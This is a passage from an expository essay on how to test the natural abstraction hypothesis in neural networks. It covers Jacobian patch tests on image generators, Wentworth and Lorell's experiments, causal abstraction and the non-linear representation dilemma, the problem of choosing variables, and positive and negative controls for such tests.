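Each singular value measures how much the image changes when the code moves in one direction, so directions with values near zero hardly affect the image. *JIVE* (2026) reports that the singular values fall off rapidly in distilled generators (fast networks trained to imitate slower ones), so a step in a random direction barely alters the image. In *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026), the directions with the largest singular values in a generator trained on small photographs coherently changed the pose, shape, viewpoint or background, and later directions had visibly weaker effects.

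To test a patch, the experimenter keeps only the rows of $J$ for that patch's pixels and takes the SVD of this smaller matrix, $J_i$. The patch is sensitive to the code directions with large singular values. A rough, local version of the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that patches far apart in the image depend strongly on the same few directions and are otherwise independent.

We can connect this to the two conditions by drawing $\delta$ from a narrow Gaussian with variance $s^2$ in every direction. Let $P$ be the projection onto the shared directions. Once $P\delta$ is known, the remaining covariance between two patches is

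$$s^2 J_1 (I - P) J_2^\top$$

In this linear approximation, mediation holds if the expression is zero. Redundancy requires each patch to respond to every shared direction strongly enough that we can infer from the patch how far the code moved along that direction.

For example, suppose the code has three entries $(a, b, c)$ and each patch has two pixels, with

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

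Both patches have a singular value of about 2.8 for $a$. The first also has one of about 1.4 for $b$, and the second has one of the same size for $c$. Summing the pixel changes in either patch and dividing by four gives the change in $a$, and the patches are independent given that change. The change in $a$ is therefore an exact natural latent.

Real patches have far more pixels, so the problem with determinism returns. Cutting a 28-by-28 MNIST image into 16 square patches gives 49 pixels per patch. With a code of 20 numbers, the exact pixel values of a single patch could easily determine the whole change in the code. That change would then be a trivial natural latent. The experimenter has to ignore singular values below some cutoff, which plays the same role as added noise.

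A small code also forces patches to overlap, just as large groups of neurons do. If two patches are each sensitive to 15 of 20 independent directions, they must share at least 10 dimensions. The number of leading directions can also depend on the training method. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) measured Jacobians in the opposite direction, from images to representations. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions in CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE but spread evenly in Barlow Twins, which was trained with a different objective. It would therefore be useful to compare an untrained generator and a few generators trained in different ways.

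Researchers who build image editors have developed nearly the same calculation. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) divides an image's pixels into any two regions and looks for code directions that change one region but not the other. (A GAN is a generator trained to fool a second network that tries to spot fakes.) *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) comes closest to the patch test. It uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. To edit one region at a time, the method computes a Jacobian for each region with respect to the network's bottleneck layer, then splits each Jacobian into a joint component, which the regions share, and an individual one. In a test of natural abstraction, the joint component would be the candidate for $\Lambda$, and the experimenter would still have to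 check that the individual components are independent.

In a diffusion model, the answer also depends on the noise level at which the experimenter measures. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) reports that the Jacobian's rank, the number of directions that matter, is lowest in a middle range of the noise schedule. A test in that range would find fewer directions for patches to share than a test near either end.

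### What Wentworth and Lorell tried

*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) mentions two early experiments. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, but this "basically did not work". Wentworth also tried to calculate local abstractions in a generative image network, which went "quite well".

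Before the generative experiment, Wentworth had tried to translate interpretable features between networks using a simple MNIST classifier. A handful of images that the classifier got wrong, or only just got right, dominated every effect, and the phenomenon he was looking for turned out to matter little. Methods based on gradients are prone to this problem. Under the usual training loss, the size of an image's gradient with respect to the score for its correct class is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to that class. An image whose correct class gets 50% probability therefore has a gradient 500 times as large as one whose correct class gets 99.9%, and counts 250,000 times as much if the method squares the gradient. Someone suggested reweighting the images. Wentworth thought this might work but had spent little time on it before moving to a generator.

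Wentworth ran the patch test on the generator, a small network trained on MNIST. Nonadjacent patches depended strongly on the same few code directions and were otherwise roughly independent. He called the prediction "basically correct", but described the work as rough heuristic testing, with no predictions carefully derived from the theory.

He then compared two generators trained on the same data. For each one, he found a code that produced approximately the same image, and he compared the directions in which the two images could change. The networks roughly agreed. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it may appear. Suppose the second generator is the first with its codes scrambled, so that $f_2(z) = f_1(g(z))$ for some smooth invertible $g$. By the chain rule,

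$$J_2 = J_1 J_g$$

and because $J_g$ is invertible, both generators can move the image in exactly the same set of directions. Two networks that have learned to produce the same images will therefore agree on this set, however different they are inside. The scrambling can change which directions have the largest singular values, so agreement about the ranking would be more informative. Wentworth accepted that the experiment revealed little about the networks' internals.

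In late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on a much more ambitious project, an image editor built on top of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Users would edit natural latents inside the network, and Wentworth and Lorell hoped these edits would match human concepts better than those made with existing tools. At each step they took the easiest and crudest option, expecting to learn something useful even if the editor failed. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from the project, which Wentworth later called a pretty major mistake.

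The gap between the two generator experiments is smaller than these verdicts imply. Wentworth later said that both had succeeded to about the same degree, but that he and Lorell had judged the editor by a stricter standard. On MNIST they counted any natural-looking change to the image as a success, while for the editor they wanted changes like moving one person's head. The MNIST result is therefore compatible with the method finding broad changes to an image but no particular object in it.

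The editor's failure is also hard to interpret, because with so many shortcuts the fault could lie in the theory, in its approximation or in the choice of activations. *Painting with concepts*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that this kind of editing is possible by other means. Users paint a concept onto part of an image or drag it somewhere else, and the program changes the generator's internal activations at those places. The program relies on learned features and doesn't test mediation or redundancy.

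Wentworth and Lorell have made public only a few paragraphs about the network experiments, in yearly plans and replies to comments, and these give no measured errors for either condition. Nobody else can tell how independent the patches were, or whether an untrained generator would have done as well. At the end of 2024, the two were working on another project with an image generator, and a year later Wentworth wrote that their main focus had moved on from natural latents. Lorell's 2026 proof about stochastic latents is purely mathematical, and he and Wentworth don't appear to have published any new experiment on a trained network by early December 2026.

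### Pixels or text?

Most interpretability researchers study language models, which Wentworth considers a mistake. He cares about patterns in the physical world, such as trees and painted rocks, and he regards text as a high-level description people have already made of that world. A statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model does not show how the link relates to actual humans and dogs. With an image generator, the researcher has to work out how lower-level patterns make up a dog before studying dogs.

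Wentworth's critics replied that images are hardly raw reality. A photograph is a grid of coloured dots that records a three-dimensional scene through a lens, from one angle. People think in terms of objects such as chairs, and text already describes the world in those terms. Wentworth considers the conversion from dots to chairs one of the main things to explain. Another critic argued that the choice of data hardly matters for most current questions, because laws such as those governing when networks become modular should be much the same for any data.

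For a test of natural abstraction, Wentworth has the better argument. Suppose the observables are two captions that both contain the word "tree". Either caption reveals the word, so it is redundant between them, but only because people had already formed the concept and named it. No single pixel value stands for a tree in this way. A test on text can show that a network has kept a human concept, but it can hardly show that the network would have formed the concept without people.

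Still, the critics are right that pixel data has its own conventions. Heavy JPEG compression, for instance, leaves visible traces in nearly every patch of a photograph, so the amount of compression could easily be part of the natural latent over distant patches, even though it is a property of the file rather than the scene.

Simulated physical systems don't require cameras or captions, but the experimenter still has to choose how to describe them. One of Wentworth and Lorell's standard test cases is a rigid object, which they represent either as connected particles or as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. If the observables are chunks of particles, each chunk stays part of the object and can keep providing information about how it moves. A fixed cell goes dark once the object has passed and then provides much less information. Image patches behave like the cells, which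 is one reason "this person's head" is harder to find than an overall change to the picture.

### Starting from the territory or from the mind

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) separates two ways to study natural abstraction. One, the territory-first approach, looks for properties of physical systems that make some summaries better than others. The gas is again the main example, because the observer barely appears in the argument from chaos to conserved quantities. Wentworth and Lorell developed natural latents mainly as part of this approach.

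In the mind-first approach, researchers would train several architectures on data from the physical world, preferably images or video, and look for convergence in what the networks represent and how they represent it. Wentworth hopes to find general laws for how a network represents structure in its environment, without having to know what that structure is. For example, if we knew that trained networks always store a repeated pattern in a certain form, we could search a network for that form and discover patterns nobody had thought to look for.

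This would turn a network into a measuring instrument, an idea that goes back to the start of the programme. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* set out to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm to identify the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. By 2023, the plan was to train a network on the environment, find the internal structures that some future theorem would show to match natural abstractions, and translate them into a human-readable form.

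The patch test combines the two approaches by taking the observables from the data and the candidate latents from a network. Natural latents specify which information distant chunks share, but not how a network will represent it. The patch test therefore assumes that the shared information lies along directions in the network's code, at least near one image. These directions may differ for a neighbouring image, so the experimenter also needs a way to decide when two directions represent the same concept.

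Wentworth says the mind-first approach is the less developed of the two. He thinks it will probably need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss (the error that training reduces), but he doesn't claim the theory answers the main question. One commenter on the 2025 plan objected that the standard version of the theory describes an idealised learner that considers every setting of the weights, while real training only explores nearby settings. If a solution has many parts that are useless until all are in place, ordinary training may take exponentially long to find it.

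That objection matters for any test with observables in the data. Suppose two 50-bit strings are random except that the parity of a secret subset of the first always equals the parity of a secret subset of the second. The shared parity is an exact natural latent, but gradient descent is very unlikely to find it if the subsets are large. A network's failure to learn the latent would then be evidence about training, not evidence that the data lacked it.

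Data can also contain more natural latents than any network would use. Adragna, in a comment on the theory, gave the example of a collection of dogs. All of them share whatever makes them dogs, but the three-legged grey ones share something more, and so might any other subset. Twenty dogs form more than a million subsets of two or more. Placing the observables in the world doesn't determine which of these latents a network will learn, so the territory-first approach also needs a theory of learning.

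*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) presents a method for recovering high-level factors from low-level measurements without specifying the concepts in advance. The paper proves that the method recovers these factors, up to simple changes in how each is written, under certain assumptions about how the measurements depend on them. In a small network trained on a divisibility task, one recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers expected the network to use. On another measure of agreement, two further concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32, while negative controls scored at most 0.14. Low scores were hard to interpret because the network might have been solving the problem another way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

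Observables in the data may miss some concepts. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 essay pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. Two photographs of a friend may both show her smiling without either revealing whether she is happy, so her happiness fails redundancy over the photographs. Another reader argued in response to the 2025 plan that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built. If so, a network could learn everything distant patches of the world have in common and still lack some of the concepts people most want it to share.

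## Does any choice avoid assuming the abstractions under test?

Suppose someone tests whether "dog" is a natural concept by choosing fur, barking and the genome as the observables. Each one identifies a dog, so the concept should pass, but the experimenter used prior knowledge of dogs to choose them. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay on concepts raised this objection, arguing that choosing properties instead of objects only moves the problem, because people use the abstraction to decide which properties matter.

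Every choice of observables assumes something about the abstractions under test, but some assumptions do more harm than others. Some guarantee a result that every network would give, even one with random weights, so the result is no evidence about what networks learn. Others make some concepts impossible to find, but the network still determines which of the remaining concepts pass. A test with this kind of limit can still provide good evidence. For example, a test on black-and-white photographs can't detect concepts of colour, but it could show that networks share concepts of shape.

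### Where the assumptions enter

Assumptions can enter through the data, the partition, the basis, or the class of maps that the experimenter allows to read out a latent.

The data can guarantee a result before anyone trains a network. Suppose the two observables are always photographs of the same species, drawn independently. The photographs are independent given the species, and each one shows the species, so the species is a natural latent by construction. Pairing photographs by photographer would instead make the photographer's style the natural latent. If all the photographs are of dogs, "dog" is a constant that holds zero bits, so the test can't find it, though it could still find breeds.

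A partition guarantees a result if one observable is a function of the other, as with two whole layers. It also guarantees a result if two networks receive the same input and both identify it. Using single pixels as observables only limits the test, since one pixel can't determine which digit an image shows.

The basis matters whenever each coordinate is a separate observable. If an experimenter trains several directions on labels for "tree" and uses them as the observables, their values will tend to agree on trees because of the labels. Learned features have nearly the opposite effect, since a good dictionary isolates each concept in one observable, so the test misses it.

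A class of maps that is too narrow limits the test, as when a linear probe misses a concept. Allowing any function causes a more serious problem.

### With unrestricted maps, untrained networks pass too

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so researchers often test claims about a network's variables by changing its activations. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, a network implements an algorithm if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a part affects the output just as changing the matching variable would.

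The standard test is the interchange intervention, the kind of swap that the benchmark on two-digit addition used. Take a task with four objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for it first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To check whether a network holds the result for the first pair, the experimenter:

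1. runs the network on a source input such as (1, 2, 3, 3), where the first pair differs, and records the part of the activations that might hold this result;
2. runs the network on a base input such as (5, 5, 4, 4), where the answer is "yes", and overwrites the same part with the recorded values;
3. checks whether the output changes to "no", as it would in the algorithm.

The score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

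The part can be a set of coordinates computed from a layer's activations, rather than a set of neurons. The experimenter applies an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and then applies $\phi^{-1}$ to convert back to activations. Distributed alignment search usually restricts $\phi$ to rotations and reflections, and trains it so that the swaps change the network's output as the hypothesized abstraction predicts.

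Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction the test is nearly empty. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- the activations at every layer identify the input;
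- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Because the activations identify the input, $\phi$ can compute the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can map the variables to whichever activations make the later layers give the required answer.

The theorem only shows that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. On the four-object task, they used a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer held the separate results there. When $\phi$ was an invertible neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

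They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

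In the largest model, an eight-layer map $\phi$ was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3000. Simpler maps reached the same accuracy only later in training, and linear ones came close only in the fully trained model. The eight-layer map's accuracy is therefore almost no help in determining when the model acquired the algorithm.

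Redundancy has the same weakness, since a layer that identifies the input also determines every function of that input. Sutter and colleagues' results show that a flexible enough map can also satisfy an added intervention requirement, even though that requirement looks much stricter.

Linear maps are a better choice, but they don't solve the problem. They sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can also combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable an experimenter is looking for. This is more likely with more expressive maps, which in one task could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a combination doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, because the network may represent it non-linearly. Nobody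 has a principled way to choose between simple maps, which may miss what a network represents, and powerful maps, which can find almost anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Translation is often necessary

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that accepting only the variables the architecture supplies would miss real structure. They defend translation, which means redescribing a network with an invertible change of variables before grouping the new variables into those of an algorithm.

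They give a hand-built network for the four-object task that needs no translation. Its first hidden layer has four neurons,

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The first two are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, and the last two do the same for the second pair. Later layers compare the results. Trained networks rarely separate the results this clearly. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on this kind of task and couldn't find any sets of neurons that held the two results, but they found both after rotating a hidden layer. If they had accepted only neurons as variables, they would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the algorithm.

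Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem and even grant that a network implements every algorithm that some translation can match to it. But they argue that not every such match is an explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces because they have a general idea of "same", they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows once they can tell up from down.

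This requirement is sensible, and Sutter and colleagues' own maps failed a version of it: when they tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps in the theorem are very hard to learn, but this is less convincing. In the main experiments on the four-object task, Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning a map for only one of the three algorithms, and they suspect that their $\phi$ was too small for it.

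Generalisation can't settle every case, because two descriptions may make identical predictions. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits for the four-object task with yes-or-no inputs. One computes whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), then outputs whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. The other computes whether the first pair matches ($D_1$) and the final answer ($D_2$). It has no variable for the second pair, but $B_2$ is "yes" exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, so an experimenter can translate the second circuit into the first without losing information.

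Some interventions become awkward in the second circuit. To change $B_1$ alone, the experimenter must set $D_1$ and also rewire $D_2$ so that it still responds to the second pair. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues more generally that a causal model's predictions are unclear until someone specifies which real actions its interventions stand for.

The mediation and redundancy conditions can't distinguish between the two descriptions. If the inputs are independent fair bits, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are independent fair bits, and so are $D_1$ and $D_2$. The only natural latent over either pair is a constant.

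### Grue and the choice of variables

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same symmetry in ordinary words. For a given future date $t$, something is "grue" if it is green and examined before $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds not examined before $t$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue". Each pair of words, "green" and "blue" or "grue" and "bleen", defines the other in the same way, so no formal rule can favour one pair, even though the date makes "grue" seem artificial to us. The two circuits have the same structure, with $D_2$ defined from $B_1$ and $B_2$ just as $B_2$ is from $D_1$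 and $D_2$.

Goodman's solution was entrenchment, meaning that people should prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. However reasonable this is in everyday life, it would defeat a test of natural abstraction. Under the hypothesis, networks arrive at human concepts without being given them, so an experimenter can't choose variables on the grounds that humans already use them.

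Causal models have a similar problem. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) starts from an example by Peter Spirtes in which two sets of variables describe one causal system equally well, and extends it to a general class of linear models. Eberhardt then asks how far interventions or a preference for simplicity can help choose between the sets.

James Woodward, who developed a leading theory of causation based on interventions, proposed judging variables by how well they serve the aim of an inquiry. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists Woodward's seven criteria for causal explanation. Good variables:

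- are clear targets for intervention;
- have unambiguous effects;
- allow someone to change each one independently of the others;
- satisfy standard screening-off conditions, under which some variables make others independent;
- enter into nearly deterministic causal relationships;
- enter into relationships that hold across different background conditions;
- give an accurate map of what depends on what.

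Some of these would help in a test of natural abstraction. Requiring independent changes rules out using all of the data as one observable and a function of it as the other, because the function's value can't change while the data stay fixed. It doesn't rule out using two layers of a network, since an experimenter can overwrite the later layer and leave the earlier one alone. The preference for determinism would even favour layers, even though determinism makes the latent trivial there. Screening off is close to mediation, so choosing observables that satisfy it would assume part of the result.

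The requirement for unambiguous effects helps an experimenter check a latent they already have. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* draws on an example by Spirtes and Richard Scheines to discuss total cholesterol as a bad causal variable. Someone can raise the total by raising either of two kinds of cholesterol, which have different effects on heart disease, so the effect of "raising cholesterol" is ambiguous. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from?* proposes a related rule that a high-level variable is good if its effect is the same however the lower level realises it. In a network, an experimenter could take several activations with the same value of $\Lambda$, swap each into the same base input, and check whether the effects agree.

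Two critics doubt that such criteria go far enough. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's 2003 theory places too few constraints on variables, so it either can't favour high-level explanations over low-level ones or favours them too much. Rice objects that scientists can look for the best variable only among those that their instruments, data and mathematics make available. Researchers should therefore claim only that a variable is the most natural of those available. This applies to interpretability too, where an experimenter may use a particular SAE mainly because someone has already trained and published it.

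### Three answers to the circularity

A defender of neutral partitions could say that experimenters should choose observables based on physics or the architecture. They only need a rule that mentions no concepts, such as "take two 500-word passages, 1000 words apart, from every document", and the resulting partition needn't be the only correct one. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing what a topic is, and experimenters can't use it to steer the test towards a favourite concept. Wentworth's appeal to locality supports rules of this kind.

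That seems right, but a neutral rule can still guarantee a trivial result, as "take two whole layers" does. It also sets a scale, because long passages favour topics and storylines, while short, neighbouring ones favour grammar.

Another answer is to start with rough observables, find a latent, use it to improve the observables, and repeat until the two are consistent. Science often works this way. Researchers needed the concept of total cholesterol before they could find that its effects were ambiguous and split it into two variables. On this view, circularity is harmless as long as each round produces predictions that could fail. Wentworth and Lorell also give a reason to expect some concepts to survive revision. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains the interactions between those parts, natural latents over them carry over to the new theory.

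However, the result of this process may depend on where it starts. With the three parity bits, each grouping has its own exact natural latent, so the experimenter has no reason to revise it. Three teams that started with different groupings could finish with three unrelated concepts. Revision is therefore much more convincing if several different starting points lead to the same answer.

The third answer is to accept that every natural latent is relative to a partition and report it that way. "Temperature is natural over these chunks of gas, with these errors" is an objective claim that anyone can check, even though a different partition may have a different latent. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a conversation about concepts such as pressure, one participant similarly argues that people may choose which large-scale quantities to track, but the world still limits which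 summaries work.

Stating a result relative to the partition used is the most accurate way to report any single result, but it makes success too easy, because for any function of the data, some partition makes it a natural latent. The hypothesis also makes the stronger prediction that different minds will reach the same concepts without being given a partition. A concept that passes under almost every reasonable partition supports this prediction far better than one that passes under a single partition, so experimenters should report how many partitions they tried and how many worked.

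### A test that assumes less

An experimenter can combine these answers by fixing the partition in advance, along with the inputs, the bins or noise level, the class of maps, and the largest acceptable errors. This prevents them from searching for a partition that gives the result they want. Otherwise, if they tried 1000 partitions and an accidental latent passed in 1% of them, they could report ten successes. Fixing these choices in advance doesn't prevent a trivial latent, and it doesn't help if the chosen partition hides the concept.

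The experimenter should also fix several partitions and require their latents to agree, meaning that each latent nearly determines the others. Suppose they take four passages, A, B, C and D, from each document. There are three ways to divide them into two observables of two passages each:

| Partition | Topic of the document | Name that appears only in A and C |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | shared | shared |
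| AC and BD | shared | not shared |
| AD and BC | shared | shared |

Requiring agreement keeps the topic and removes the name. It would also expose the parity example. But it can't remove something present in every passage, such as a website's standard footer. It may also reject a real concept that exists at only one scale, such as the temperature of a single piston.

Random rotations and untrained networks can serve as negative controls, where the test should not find the claimed result. To check a claim about particular neurons, an experimenter can rotate the layer at random, divide the new coordinates into groups of the same sizes, and repeat the test. If the result doesn't change, it can't be evidence that those neurons are special. If it disappears, the original axes mattered, but this could be due to the training algorithm, as with the extreme values that Adam produces. Rotation is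 useless as a control when the whole layer is one observable, because rotating the layer doesn't change either condition.

Testing the maps on untrained networks shows how much of a result comes from the architecture, the inputs and the maps themselves. Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer maps would fail this control. Some of their smaller trained models also matched an algorithm for a task they couldn't do, so trained networks that lack the relevant ability are another good control. Experimenters could use only maps that can't match the algorithm to either kind of network. Probing researchers have suggested related checks, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise. Experimenters can also test the maps on unseen names or objects.

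This rule doesn't fully resolve the dilemma, because a trained network might represent a concept in a form that only more powerful maps can extract. An untrained network can also preserve real structure from its input. If the average brightness of two image patches is a natural latent in the data, a simple probe may recover it from the activations of a network with random weights. That would show that training wasn't needed to make brightness readable, but brightness would still be a natural latent over the patches.

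A test that never finds anything might be too weak, so the experimenter also needs a positive control, a case with a known latent that the test should find. Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network can provide one. Each input is 0 or 1, a fair coin decides whether both pairs of inputs match or both differ, and the rest is chosen at random. The first two hidden neurons are $X_1$ and the last two are $X_2$. Each observable reveals the coin, because its neurons are both zero only when its pair matches. The observables are independent given the coin, so the coin is an exact natural latent holding one bit.

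If the test misses this latent, the test is at fault. For example, if each of the four neurons is a separate observable, any one of them leaves about 0.69 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Rotation can also cause a miss. The layer has five possible states, and after almost any rotation, each new pair of coordinates identifies the state completely. The two pairs then share two bits instead of one, so the coin fails the mediation condition by one bit.

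For a language model, the experimenter could insert the same randomly chosen code word into both passages of a document. With 16 equally likely words, the test should find four extra bits of shared information. Success would show that the test can detect a latent of that size and kind, but a code word is much easier to find than a concept that a network spreads over many words and directions. The experimenter should therefore plant several latents, including faint ones and ones that only a non-linear map can read.

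None of these controls removes an assumption built into all the data. If people chose every photograph because it showed a recognisable object, different partitions and separately trained networks could all agree on objects because of that selection. Repeating the test on images from fixed cameras or robots would help, although people still choose where to place the cameras.
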